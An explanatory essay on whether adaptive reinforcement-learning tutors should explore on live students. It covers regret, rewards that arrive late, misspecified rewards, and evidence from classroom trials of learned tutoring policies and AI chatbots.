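# Safe exploration in adaptive tutoring: the case against training on live students, and the alternatives

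## How a reinforcement-learning tutor learns, and what exploration means for a student

An adaptive tutor is a program that decides which exercise a student does next, how hard it is, and whether it comes with a hint. Teachers and psychologists can write the rules for those decisions by hand. With reinforcement learning, the program works them out by trial and error. It takes an action, records what follows, and shifts towards the actions that have led to better results. It also has to explore, which means choosing some actions whose effects are still uncertain in order to learn what they do. In tutoring, those actions affect a student, so safe exploration is the problem of learning from them without harming the student, or at least keeping the harm below some limit.

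The idea dates back to at least 1960, when Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the theory of sequential decisions, published both an early textbook on that theory and a two-page paper suggesting that computers could fit the order of lessons to each student. Two years later his doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried a teaching machine of this kind on real students, and he meant it to learn from them and improve as more of them used it.

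### One mistake, one decision

*Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* (Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin, 2025) describes a tutor simple enough to follow through a single decision. The tutor appears as a cartoon owl in a reading app and acts only when a child makes a mistake. The researchers tried out the app in a German primary school.

An eight-year-old girl has just split a word into the wrong syllables. The tutor reads the *state*, its record of her current situation: the difficulty of the game, the help she has had with this word and in this session, her mistakes so far, her reaction time, and the position of a slider on which she regularly rates how much she likes the app. (A tutor that chooses whole exercises would typically include a pre-test score and her earlier answers.) It then takes one of three *actions*: encouraging her, pointing her to a hint, or showing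 the solution. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. She tries again, and the result produces a *reward*, the number that training is meant to maximize. Here a wrong answer earns zero, and a right answer earns the share of her answers in the current game that have been correct.

Last comes the learning. For each action in each state the tutor holds an estimate of all the reward still to come if it takes that action now and the best available ones afterwards. After every result it moves the estimate towards

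reward just received + γ × best estimate in the new state,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An example with invented numbers shows how much one answer changes an estimate. Suppose the estimates are 3.0 for the solution, 2.5 for the hint and 2.4 for the remark, and γ is 0.9. The tutor gives the hint and she answers correctly. Six of her ten answers in this game have been right, so the reward is 0.6. If the best estimate in her new state is 3.0, the formula gives 0.6 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.3. A tutor that closes a tenth of the gap each time raises its estimate for the hint from 2.5 to 2.58. The owl makes the same kind of correction with a neural network, which spreads each correction over similar states.

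The tutor gave the hint, even though the solution had the higher estimate, because the hint's estimate of 2.5 would otherwise never have changed. A tutor that always takes the top-rated action would have kept showing the solution for as long as it yielded a reward of about 3, whether the hint was really worth 1 or 3.3. Such a tutor can learn that its usual choice is worse than estimated, but not that an untried exercise is better. One try provides little evidence. With these numbers, the hint needs ten good results before its estimate passes 3.0, and at the time of each of those tries the tutor still rates the solution higher.

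Riedmann and colleagues used a common rule to force such tries. At first, 45% of the owl's choices were random, and that share fell gradually to 8%. One random pick in three lands on the top-rated action anyway, so in about 30% of the earliest choices the owl took an action it had rated lower. The random share took 1,850 interactions to fall to 8%, and an average child had roughly 1,800 in the five weeks. If each tablet kept its own count, the owl was still choosing at random more than 8% of the time until almost the last session.

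*Convergence* is the point at which further training no longer changes the policy much. The owl made about 544 choices per child and the rewards rose, but its policy had not converged by the end. Riedmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of training steps possible in a real school.

A converged policy is not necessarily a good one. In 2000 Beck, Woolf and Beal trained an arithmetic tutor for sixth-graders to keep the time per problem short, and it did. A policy can do that by picking quick exercises, regardless of how much the children learn from them.

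### Bandits, and rewards that come late

Bandit algorithms (named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine) are a simpler family of methods. They compare a handful of options and shift students towards whichever has done best so far, without planning several steps ahead. They suit choices such as which of four hints to attach to a problem, because the student's next answer shows whether the hint helped. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 trials of adaptive teaching. In the largest, a bandit chose hints for 27,268 people in an online biology class, and its hints led to more accurate answers than random hints did.

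A bandit algorithm chooses badly when an exercise's benefit comes late. Practice with common denominators may produce a run of wrong answers today but help in three weeks, when the pupil starts adding fractions. A bandit that judges exercises only by the next answer will choose something easier. Full reinforcement learning has to credit the early exercise for the later score.

Bassen, Balaji and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, faced the problem when they let a tutor learn in real time on a large online course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, that system's reward was based on the difference between test scores before and after the course. The algorithm therefore gets a single number at the end and has to divide the credit among everything the learner did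 on the way. With three options at each of twenty steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes through a course. The update rule above avoids trying them all. It moves the estimate for the last exercise towards the test result, and the estimate for the exercise before it towards the estimate for the last, so credit passes back one step at a time over many students. This is the main reason full reinforcement learning usually needs many more trials than a bandit does.

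A second kind of uncertainty, easily confused with the first, is about what the pupil knows. The tutor has to infer this from answers, often with a statistical method called knowledge tracing, and it can set a quiz to improve the estimate. *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls this probing. In its simulated classroom, a tutor that quizzes too often disrupts the learning it is trying to measure. But a quiz at least benefits the pupil who takes it, because the tutor can then choose a more suitable exercise, whereas most of what a tutor learns from trying an exercise of unknown value may help only other pupils.

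### Where the trials take place

The owl's later learning was *live training*, meaning that its policy changed in response to real children while it was teaching them. A tutor can also train on *simulated students*, programs that answer and learn as a student might, as Jiang and colleagues' tutors did. Bad choices there waste computing time. Or it can learn from *recorded data*, the logs of past students with the actions a tutor took and the results. This puts no new students at risk, but the logs show only what followed the actions taken, so researchers need corrections such as importance weighting to judge a policy that would have chosen different actions.

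Real systems mix these. The owl's first estimates came from the logs of 144 children who had used the app earlier, which avoided a *cold start*, the period when a new system has little or no data and chooses almost at random.

Chung and colleagues went further in that direction. Their tutor taught Python to high-school students in Taipei, using a model of how students learn that came from a pilot the summer before. Before each exercise, it simulated many possible sequences in that model, picked the best, and assigned the first difficulty level in that sequence. It continually updated its estimates of how much each student knew, how fast she was learning, and how far she was likely to get. That made it adaptive, but adapting to a student differs from live training, in which one student's results change the policy that teaches the next. The project's exploration took place earlier, in one arm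 of the pilot, where about thirty students practised on exercises of random difficulty.

### What exploration has bought

The usual reference for how well learned policies teach is a 2019 review by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill in the *International Journal of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. They gathered controlled experiments with real learners that compared a learned policy with another way of ordering instruction. In 21 of 36 studies, at least one learned policy beat every alternative in the experiment. The total is uncertain, because the review also gives it as 41 and its outcome categories add up to 40, but 21 is more than half of any of these. Only one study clearly favored the alternative, which was also an adaptive program, with settings its designers had chosen by hand.

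The successes are concentrated in certain kinds of task, so that result is weaker than it sounds. Learned policies did better in 11 of 14 studies of flashcard-like tasks such as foreign vocabulary, where psychologists already have good models of forgetting. In ten studies, the tutor chose the type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve. Four of those found a general gain, and four more found a gain only for weaker students. When one topic builds on another, as in most of a mathematics curriculum, no study found a clear advantage. Results were also weak in classrooms, where three of 15 studies found a learned policy better overall and four found it better for some students.

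A school should compare a learned policy with *baseline instruction*, meaning what the students would have received without the learning tutor, such as a fixed sequence written by a teacher. Yet 17 of the 24 studies that reported a benefit compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other policies of no proven merit. About a third of the studies that did not report a benefit did the same. Random ordering is sometimes a reasonable comparison, since it spaces out vocabulary fairly well, but teachers would seldom use it.

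A recent trial shows how much this choice can matter. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), a learned policy decided when students could use generative AI. On the final test, these students scored 0.59 standard deviations (SD) higher than students with constant access. SD is the usual unit for effects on test scores, and a gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. But the students under the policy scored about the same as students who never had access (a difference of −0.07 SD), so without that third group the policy would have looked very effective.

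Newer work has not changed the picture much. In a 2025 review in the same journal as Doroudi's, Riedmann and colleagues asked for more evaluation with actual users. The request is reasonable because, in a count they cite, 37 of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education relied on logged interactions or simulated data. Chung and colleagues list 31 trials, all with real learners, though some of the adaptive systems tested use no reinforcement learning. Fourteen trials found a significant benefit, twelve found none, and five had partial or mixed results.

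Their own trial is some of the better evidence in favour. It ran for five months in ten schools, and the analysis covers 770 students. Everyone had the same lessons and the same chatbot, but half got exercises chosen by the learned policy and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard, which is a fair stand-in for ordinary practice. On a written exam without computers, the first group scored 0.15 SD higher. Nearly all of the difference came from beginners, who gained about 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python had no measurable gain. The result is not conclusive, because the analysis leaves out 154 final-year students whose tutor was switched on a month late. With them included, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.12 SD and is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Still, the method can beat a sensible alternative in real schools, at least for novices,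 and this policy did so with its random trials confined to a pilot.

### Whose trials they are

A program learning a board game can lose a million games overnight without harming anyone, but the owl made all 544 of its choices per child during school hours. How much that matters is debatable. Jiang and colleagues remark that choices in education are less critical than in medicine or drone flight. That is surely right for a single choice, since a badly chosen exercise wastes only a few minutes, but a policy that chooses badly for weeks can do more harm. Chung and colleagues equate their 0.15 SD gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on one published benchmark. If that conversion holds for gains, then a policy that lowered scores by 0.15 SD would set students back by six to nine months.

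Exploration also benefits different students from the ones it puts at risk. The tutor runs its trials on early students, and later students get the improved policy. A school considering live training has to ask how much the early students could lose, and whether the tutor could learn the same things without them.

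## How poor early recommendations harm learning, and how many students they reach

A tutor that has taught few students may set work that is too hard or too easy, give help that does the student's thinking for her, take up course time that would have been better spent on other work, or put her off the subject. Teachers and textbooks make the same mistakes, but an untrained policy makes them more often because its choices are close to random.

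### Work at the wrong level

Vassoyan, Vie and Lemberger (2023), in *Towards Scalable Adaptive Learning with Graph Neural Networks and Reinforcement Learning*, give an idea of how often random recommendations are at the wrong level. They cut six online courses into short texts, between 11 and 33 per course, and built simulated students who learned from a text only at its proper place in the original order. The students reported that they didn't understand a text if it came too early and that it was too easy if it came too late. A random policy chose a text at the right level about once per session regardless of course length, since a course with 33 texts, for example, gives 33 tries with a 1-in-33 chance each. Vassoyan and colleagues point out that real students are more forgiving, because many topics make sense in more than one order. Once per session is therefore close to a worst case for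 a tutor that starts with no information about prerequisites.

A student who lacks the prerequisites for an exercise learns little from it, and if the next topic builds on this one, she arrives unprepared for that too. The Taipei trial of Chung and colleagues gives some idea of the harm, although it measured the gain from well-matched exercises rather than the loss from poorly matched ones. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, an article from an American think tank, attributes nearly all of the 0.15 SD gain to engagement. Students whose exercises suited them spent more time on task and made more attempts, but they did not complete more problems or get harder ones. If that explanation is right, the main harm of a badly matched exercise is that the student puts in less effort. The comparison group in Taipei followed a sensible order from easy to hard, so students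 given exercises in a random order would presumably have learned even less.

Exercises on material the student has already mastered mostly waste time. When Bassen and colleagues trained a scheduler live, early learners worked through about ten activities and later ones about four, for the same gain in test scores. The activities took about five minutes each, so the early learners spent an extra half hour on a course meant to last 90 minutes at most. That hardly matters to an adult taking one short course, but in a school with three mathematics lessons a week, the same proportion of wasted work would keep the class from reaching some topics by the end of the year. Some repetition is useful because people forget, so an exercise that bores a student today may help her in a month.

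### Too much help, and giving up

The owl in the German reading app could show a child the solution after a mistake. That may be appropriate when she is stuck, but a child who reads off the answer can get the next try right without learning how to split the word. A recent experiment with an AI tutor called Numi suggests a similar problem. FutureEd's *From the Field* reports that after an error, students without the AI could see a worked example, which is easy to skim, while Numi took its students through the problem one step at a time. The researchers think this is why the AI helped. An exploring tutor has to try both kinds of help, so it will show worked examples to some students for whom they are the wrong choice.

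Discouragement is harder to measure. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) cites a rule of thumb among researchers that only about 5% of students use educational software as directed. A run of impossible exercises in the first week could easily make some of the others quit. Quitting also distorts what the tutor learns. If the reward is the gain from pre-test to post-test, a student who leaves early never produces a reward, so a policy that drives away weak students can look better than one that keeps them. Designers can avoid this if they decide beforehand to count students who quit as having gained nothing.

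Lost time is the easiest damage to repair. If the tutor wastes three lessons in October, a teacher who notices can go over the topic again in November, although she has to take those hours from something else. She can also teach a missing prerequisite during the course, but this gets harder every week because later topics depend on it. After the final exam it is usually too late. The grade stays on the record and may determine which course or college the student can enter. A student who has dropped mathematics because she thinks she is bad at it is unlikely to return when the tutor improves. A week of poor recommendations therefore does more harm shortly before an exam, or just before students choose their subjects, than at the start of a long course.

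### How much harm teaching software has done

The clearest measurement comes from a high school in Turkey, where Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, let students practise mathematics with a chatbot and then tested them without it. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then sat an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

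The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions included the solutions and the mistakes that teachers expected, and required it to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than those with only books. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is a loss of 0.054 from an average of 0.321, or about 0.2 SD. The GPT Tutor students did about as well on the exam as those with only books.

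Bastani and colleagues considered whether the loss arose because students had learned errors from GPT Base or because they had used it as a crutch. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But most of its errors were logical ones, and students did not do clearly worse on the exam problems where such errors had been frequent in practice. The researchers therefore favor the second explanation, which also fits the students' most common message to the chatbot, "What is the answer?"

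The students in the GPT Base classes did not believe they had learned less than the others. A student who is unaware of a loss has no reason to ask for extra lessons to make up for it, and a tutor could not detect this kind of harm from students' own ratings.

A trial at the University of Maryland found a larger loss, but the result is much harder to interpret. The university planned to offer an AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, and Barshay reports that the provost asked for a test first. In autumn 2025, the researchers gave the assistant to 15 of 30 instructors, chosen at random among those who taught the same or similar courses. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered questions from each course's materials. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, analyzes the results for 2,379 students.

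Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower when students had access to the tutor, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD and not statistically significant. Participation on the course website, which includes discussions, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 SD in the same-course comparison, and the number of days students were active there fell by 0.51 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students (usually those whose parents did not complete college) as for other students. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on a student's own work.

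These figures fit the idea that students asked the tutor instead of doing the coursework, but few students used it. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 divided by 0.15). A fall that large would take an average student into the bottom 1%, which one or two sessions with a chatbot can't plausibly do.

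So either the tutor affected non-users too, for example by changing how their instructors taught, or much of the difference has another cause. With 15 instructors on each side, a few strict graders could move the average considerably. Bartanen, an education professor, also notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in the mode that guides students towards an answer, so the trial mostly tested a question-answering service. The trial is a good reason to test a tutor on some classes before giving it to 40,000 students. But it is weak evidence of how much a tutor harms the students who use it, and the Turkish result deserves more weight on that question.

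Other AI tutors have helped students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested one on 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good results. Access raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students with free access did better than those who had to read on their own first, which is the opposite of what the Turkish trial would suggest. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain of 0.25 SD that was still there a week later. The Turkish exams came straight after practice, so they can't show whether the loss lasted. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, and mixed results when students had to work without AI.

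All of these tutors were fixed and did not train on live students. The trials therefore show that teaching software can lower achievement, and roughly by how much. They do not show that exploration caused any harm, but they help to estimate how much it could cause. GPT Base and GPT Tutor ran on the same model in the same school, and their students' exam results differed by about 0.18 SD. A tutor learning live which of the two sets of instructions to use would have to give some students the worse one.

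### Regret, and loss against baseline instruction

The standard measure of what exploration costs is *regret*. For each student, take the expected result of the best available option and subtract the expected result of the option she actually got. Regret is the sum of these differences over all students:

regret = Σ (expected result of best option − expected result of option given).

Suppose a tutor has two versions of a lesson. With version A, 70% of students pass the test at the end, and with version B, 55% do. Without data to show which is better, the tutor splits 400 students evenly. The 200 who get B are each 15 percentage points less likely to pass than they would have been with A, so the regret, or expected number of extra failures, is 200 × 0.15 = 30. If the tutor instead gives B to only 20% of the students, 80 get the worse version and the regret falls to 12.

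Regret is useful for comparing algorithms, but it is the wrong measure of harm to students. It compares them with students who got the best option from the start, and nobody could have offered them that, because nobody knew which option was best. The fairer comparison is with baseline instruction:

loss against baseline = Σ (expected result of baseline instruction − expected result of option given).

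A negative loss is a gain. The two measures differ by the number of students times the distance between the best option and the baseline, so regret can be large even when the students as a group are better off. In the example, everything depends on how many students would have passed without the tutor:

| Pass rate under baseline instruction | Even split of A and B | 80% get A, 20% get B |
|---|---|---|
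| 70% | 30 more failures | 12 more failures |
| 65% | 10 more failures | 8 fewer failures |
| 55% | 30 fewer failures | 48 fewer failures |

The regret is 30 in every row of the middle column and 12 in every row of the last. If the school already teaches version A, each student who gets B is worse off than without the tutor, so regret and loss are the same. If the school already teaches B, the tutor leaves no student worse off, and those who get A do better.

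The totals can hide losses to individuals. In the middle row with the 80/20 split, there are 8 fewer failures overall than under the baseline, but this combines 16 fewer among the 320 students with version A and 8 more among the 80 students with version B. A school that cares about each student has to consider the worst option the tutor might choose as well as the average.

The size of the gap in pass rates also determines how long the tutor has to keep trying both versions. By the usual statistical formula, a trial needs about 160 students per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 55%. Giving version B to 160 students would cause 24 extra failures. If B's pass rate were 65%, the trial would need about 1,370 students per version and would cause about 69 extra failures. The total would be higher even though each student would risk less, because so many more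 students would have to take part. A bandit algorithm can reduce the number of extra failures by moving students to the leading version sooner, but it risks settling on the wrong one. When the difference is that small, a school may sensibly decide it doesn't need to find out which version is better.

### A thousand learners for twelve activities

A tutor that plans a whole course needs far more students than a trial comparing two lessons when one is much more effective. Vassoyan and colleagues estimate that the scheduler built by Bassen and colleagues needed about 1,000 learners to reach an effective policy for 12 activities. A school with 120 pupils a year in the course would take over eight years to teach that many. The estimate of 1,000 is rough, and it counts the learners the scheduler taught while it was improving, not the number it harmed. In the scheduler's trial, early learners scored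 no worse than later ones.

A large platform with 100,000 new learners a year reaches its first thousand within four days. If the course is short, these early learners are 1% of the year's intake, while at the school every pupil for eight years is an early learner. A long course removes much of that advantage. When the reward is a test at the end of a year, the platform enrolls 100,000 people before the first results arrive, all under a policy that has not been updated on any test results.

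The tutor needs so many students partly because a course has so many possible routes, about 1.3 billion for the 12 activities in the Bassen scheduler. Bassen and colleagues simplified the problem by having the scheduler ignore the order of past activities. It recorded only a learner's answers to six pre-test questions, which activities she had done, and whether she had got each one right. That still allows about 34 million different records (3¹² × 2⁶), nearly all of which will never occur, so a neural network has to generalize from similar cases. When the researchers tried a more detailed record on simulated learners, training became too slow to use with real ones.

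Good sequences can also be rare. Suppose a topic becomes clear only if a student starts with three particular activities in the right order. If the tutor picks at random, about one student in 1,320 will get that sequence, and that student's result may be luck. A year's course has hundreds of exercises, and Bassen and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning has difficulty with long sequences even with records from hundreds of thousands of learners.

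Differences between pupils raise the number again. If one lesson suits most pupils but another suits those who are new to the language of instruction, the tutor needs separate evidence about the second group. Suppose they make up 5% of a yearly intake of 120, or six pupils. At 160 pupils per version, comparing two lessons would take 53 years. In practice the tutor will pool them with everyone else and choose what works for the majority. It learns most slowly about the pupils who differ most from the others, even though they might benefit most from an adaptive tutor.

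Meanwhile, a new syllabus or a different primary school curriculum can make old results misleading. Bassen and colleagues say that scheduling models need retraining from time to time, especially when the learners change. Vassoyan and colleagues also note that the Bassen scheduler represented each activity as a fixed slot in its input, so adding a thirteenth activity would mean training it again from the beginning. A school that revises its course every five years would do so before an eight-year learning period ended.

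A tutor may need fewer than 1,000 learners if it has information about the material. Vassoyan and colleagues gave their tutor the keywords of each text, so it could use results for one text to learn about related ones. After about 50 simulated students, it placed nearly all 11 texts of the shortest course correctly and about half of the 33 in the longest. Those students all followed one strict and perfectly consistent rule, which made the tutor's learning much easier than it would be in a classroom.

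### Converging on the wrong goal

Training on more students does not help if the reward is wrong. *PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026) trained a tutor on simulated students to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing. The tutor lost one point for every step, gained one for a correct quiz answer, lost a fifth of a point for a wrong one, and gained 500 for bringing the student to mastery of all the concepts. A correct quiz answer therefore offset the penalty for its step, while teaching and reviewing always lost a point. The simulated students never forgot anything, so reviewing had no lasting value either.

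After 2,000 rounds of training, the tutor did well by its own measure, bringing students to mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 for a fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing. Quizzes made up between 36% and 39% of its actions, depending on how much detail it had about the student, compared with a third in the fixed cycle. Review fell to about 30%. Hallmark calls this policy "quiz-dominant", which overstates a small difference, and quizzes are a good way to strengthen memory. The drop in review is more worrying because real students forget. A tutor trained this way would bring students to "mastery" sooner, but they might forget much of the material by the summer, and its reward would not measure that loss.

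The Turkish trial suggests how much such a mistake could harm real students. A live-trained tutor that could offer either books alone or GPT Base, and was rewarded for correct answers during practice, would correctly learn that GPT Base raises practice scores by almost half. It would converge on giving GPT Base to everyone, although exam results would be 17% lower than with books alone. The owl's reward has a similar weakness, because a right answer on the next try counts the same whether the child worked it out or had just seen the solution. Rewarding time or activity in the app is also flawed, since a student can be busy without mastering anything. *MC-CPO* (2026), a paper on safe tutoring policies, raises this concern among others.

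For such a tutor, measured regret would fall towards zero while students' exam results got worse. The losses from a cold start fall on early students and shrink as the policy improves, but a wrong reward harms later students too, because more training only makes the policy better at earning that reward. The school will discover the problem only if it also tests students on something the tutor was not trained to improve, such as an exam taken some weeks later without the tutor's help.

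## What happened when tutors learned on live students

Three trials give the most direct evidence on whether live training harms the first students. In each, a full reinforcement-learning tutor trained on live students, and the researchers tested what those students had learned. None found a significant loss compared with students without such a tutor. How reassuring this is for a school depends on what protected the early students and how large a loss each trial could have detected.

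### A short course for Amazon employees

Bassen and colleagues asked whether early participants suffer. Over several months, they recruited 1,987 volunteers by email from among Amazon employees for a short introduction to linear algebra. The scheduler chose the activities for 1,830 of them. Another 91 worked through all twelve activities in an order set by an instructional designer, and 66 chose their own activities. Everyone took the same six-question test before and after the course, and nobody saw the answers until the end.

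To look for early harm, the researchers divided the scheduler's learners into groups of 100 in the order they joined, and plotted each group's average gain and completion rate. Both stayed level from the first group onwards. Even the early learners did about ten activities, fewer than the twelve in the fixed sequence.

The scheduler's reward explains much of this. In simulations, earlier versions had served early learners less well, so the researchers made the reward more cautious. Over a whole course it came to

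reward = 1 + number of test questions improved − 0.2 × number of activities,

where a question counts as improved if the learner got it wrong before the course and right afterwards. If two learners each improve on two questions, the scheduler earns 2.2 for the one who did four activities and 1.0 for the one who did ten, so short courses pay in the long run. The timing pulled the other way. The scheduler gained a full point as soon as it assigned an activity, and lost 1.2 points for that activity only when the course ended. An untrained scheduler therefore leaned towards long courses. It began close to the full set of activities and gradually learned what it could leave out. Starting from the other end would have been riskier, because a learner who goes to the final test after one activity may miss something she needs, while a learner who does ten loses only some time.

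The course was new and had no records to train on, so Bassen and colleagues wrote two kinds of simulated learner. In the first, a learner either has a skill or lacks it, but may guess right without it or slip despite having it. In the second, ability varies continuously and some questions are harder than others. The researchers used these simulated learners to choose the reward, what to record about each learner, and the algorithm. Q-learning, the method behind the reading-app owl, needed tens of thousands of steps to improve, while proximal policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, needed hundreds. Results from such simulations don't always hold for real users. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) compared two ways of choosing exercises, and the one that did better in simulation did worse with real users. In the Amazon course, at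 least, the more cautious reward seems to have worked with people as it had in simulation.

The level line is less reassuring than it looks, because it also means that the scheduler never got better at raising scores. Without such an improvement, early learners couldn't fall behind later ones. Training only shortened the course. The scheduler's learners gained significantly more than those in the fixed sequence, but training can't explain that advantage, because the first hundred learners, taught when the scheduler had learned almost nothing, gained as much as the rest. Perhaps a nearly random order suited these activities, or perhaps the 91 people in the fixed sequence happened to do badly.

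That comparison group is also larger than expected. Bassen and colleagues report that they randomly assigned 2.5% of participants to each of the two comparison groups, which should have put about 50 people in each. This one had 91, which would almost never happen by chance, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Even so, the group is too small to show how the first learners would have done without the scheduler, because averaged over the whole trial, it had only about five people for every hundred the scheduler taught.

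The setting also made a bad order of activities less harmful than it would be in a school course where one topic builds on another. The participants were adult volunteers, and each activity made sense on its own. Any risk may have fallen on the later learners, some of whom complained that they had too little to do. Such complaints became more common as the scheduler cut activities.

### A mathematics guide for children

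Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, used the same algorithm with children in grades 3 to 5. The children worked online at home during the pandemic, on a problem about volume. They measured a box of chocolates, calculated how many it held and what it weighed, and decided whether a boat could carry it. The study gave 269 children the problem as part of a story, with a friendly monster in a chat panel as their guide. When a child wrote to it, the guide sent a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley. The other 70 children did the same mathematics with no story, hints or guide.

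The guide's reward was mainly the child's gain on an eight-question test, with a small bonus for replies she marked as helpful and a tiny deduction for each hint. If the child quit before the end, the guide lost eight points, as much as the largest possible gain, so driving weak pupils away would not increase its reward.

The policy changed after about every ten children and had still not converged after 28 updates, although in simulations a couple of hundred students had been enough. Ruan and colleagues suggest two reasons, the first of which is noise. Individual gains had a standard deviation of 1.89 points, so the average for ten children is typically about 0.6 points too high or too low by chance. The difference between the children with the guide and those without it was only 0.4 points. An update could easily have moved the policy in the wrong direction if, say, three of the ten children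 were tired.

The second reason is that the researchers added new sources of recruits as they went along, and average pre-test scores went up and down. A child who starts with seven out of eight can gain only one point, so the same policy appears to get much worse when a group of strong pupils follows a group of weak ones. Ruan and colleagues suggest keeping the mix of pre-test scores stable, which is easier in a school with a known class list than in open recruitment.

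Although the policy had not settled, it did no visible harm. The analysis excluded children who took a test twice. Among the rest, the 258 with the guide gained an average of 0.84 points and the 68 without it gained 0.44. The difference was not statistically significant, and the children without the guide had started higher, which left them less room to improve. Ruan and colleagues also report that children with the guide matched or exceeded the comparison group's average throughout training.

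One likely reason is that the guide had few ways to do harm. Educators and designers had written its hints and prompts, and its least useful reply, the smiley, left a child about as well off as having no guide. Having no guide is also an easy comparison, since a teacher or an ordinary program would have offered some help.

The children who most needed help may have benefited most. The 41 who started with two points or fewer gained about two points each. Some of that gain is expected, because a child who does badly through bad luck tends to do better next time. These children seemed to gain more than similar children without the guide, but the comparison group had only about 14 children and the difference was not significant.

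In a second study, the researchers trained a fixed policy to imitate the average behavior of all the versions from the first study, then used it with new children from more varied and less wealthy areas. Because the policy was frozen, no child's result changed what the next child received. The 17 children with the guide gained 0.7 points, while the 18 without it lost 0.2, a difference that was again not significant. Among the weakest starters, those with the guide again gained over two points. Their advantage over similar children without it was significant before correcting for the number of comparisons but not after, and it rested on about a dozen children. Freezing a policy after a first round of learning is a sensible way to spare later pupils from further experiments, but 35 children are too few to show whether this policy was worth keeping.

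### The owl against a schedule written by experts

The comparison for the cartoon owl was harder. Riedmann and colleagues gave 29 children the learning owl and 27 the original app, in which the owl gave feedback on a fixed schedule that educational psychologists had designed. All the children used the app during the same five weeks, once or twice a week for 45 minutes, so every child with the learning owl was one of its early students.

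Both groups read much better at the end. The average child with the learning owl rose from the 38th percentile to the 53rd, and the average child with the fixed schedule rose from the 34th to the 51st. The fixed-schedule group gained about three percentile points more, which is not a statistically significant difference, but the trial does not rule out harm from the learning owl. Its statistics imply that the owl's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 percentile points worse than the experts' schedule to 6 points better. The worst case in that range would cancel most of what the children gained in five weeks.

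The motivation scores are weak evidence of harm. On a five-point scale, motivation fell from 4.61 to 4.08 with the learning owl and from 4.49 to 4.17 with the fixed schedule. Only the first drop was significant. Riedmann and colleagues conclude that motivation fell significantly more with the learning owl, but their own direct comparison of the two drops found no significant difference. It is also unclear whether exploration would explain any difference, since the researchers suspect that the learning version's regular requests to rate the app may have annoyed the children.

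### Bandits in three university classes

Teachers can use a bandit algorithm, such as the popular Thompson sampling, in a single class. For each option, the algorithm keeps a range of plausible success rates, which narrows as results come in. When a new student arrives, it draws one rate at random from each range and gives her the option with the highest draw. It usually picks the option that is ahead, but it still sometimes picks one that is behind, as long as there is real doubt about how good that option is.

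When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the range is usually a beta distribution, Beta(1 + successes, 1 + failures). Suppose 8 of 12 students succeeded after hint A and 5 of 12 after hint B. The ranges are then Beta(9, 5) and Beta(6, 8). The number drawn for hint A is higher 88% of the time, so the algorithm is already sending that share of students to hint A. Yet if the two hints were equally good, a gap of three or more successes would turn up in about 30% of such comparisons.

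*Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm* (Williams, Nogas and colleagues, 2021) describes how three university instructors used this method for online homework. After attempting a problem, each student received one version of a supporting message and rated its helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the algorithm used the rating as its reward.

| What the class compared | Students who got each version | Average rating (as a share of 10) |
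|---|---|---|
| Numerical explanation / analogy | 46 / 56 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Answer only / hint / worked solution | 2 / 6 / 60 | 0.25 / 0.58 / 0.79 |
| Feedback / feedback and a prompt to review | 18 / 18 | 0.90 / 0.91 |

The second class shows the method's appeal and its danger. An even split would have given about 45 of the 68 students the bare answer or the hint, but the algorithm gave those versions to only eight. By the end it was giving almost everyone the worked solution. It shifted this quickly partly because the researchers counted each rating ten times, to make the most of small classes. If each rating had counted once, the same data would have given an 86% chance that the worked solution was best. None of the differences in the three classes was statistically significant.

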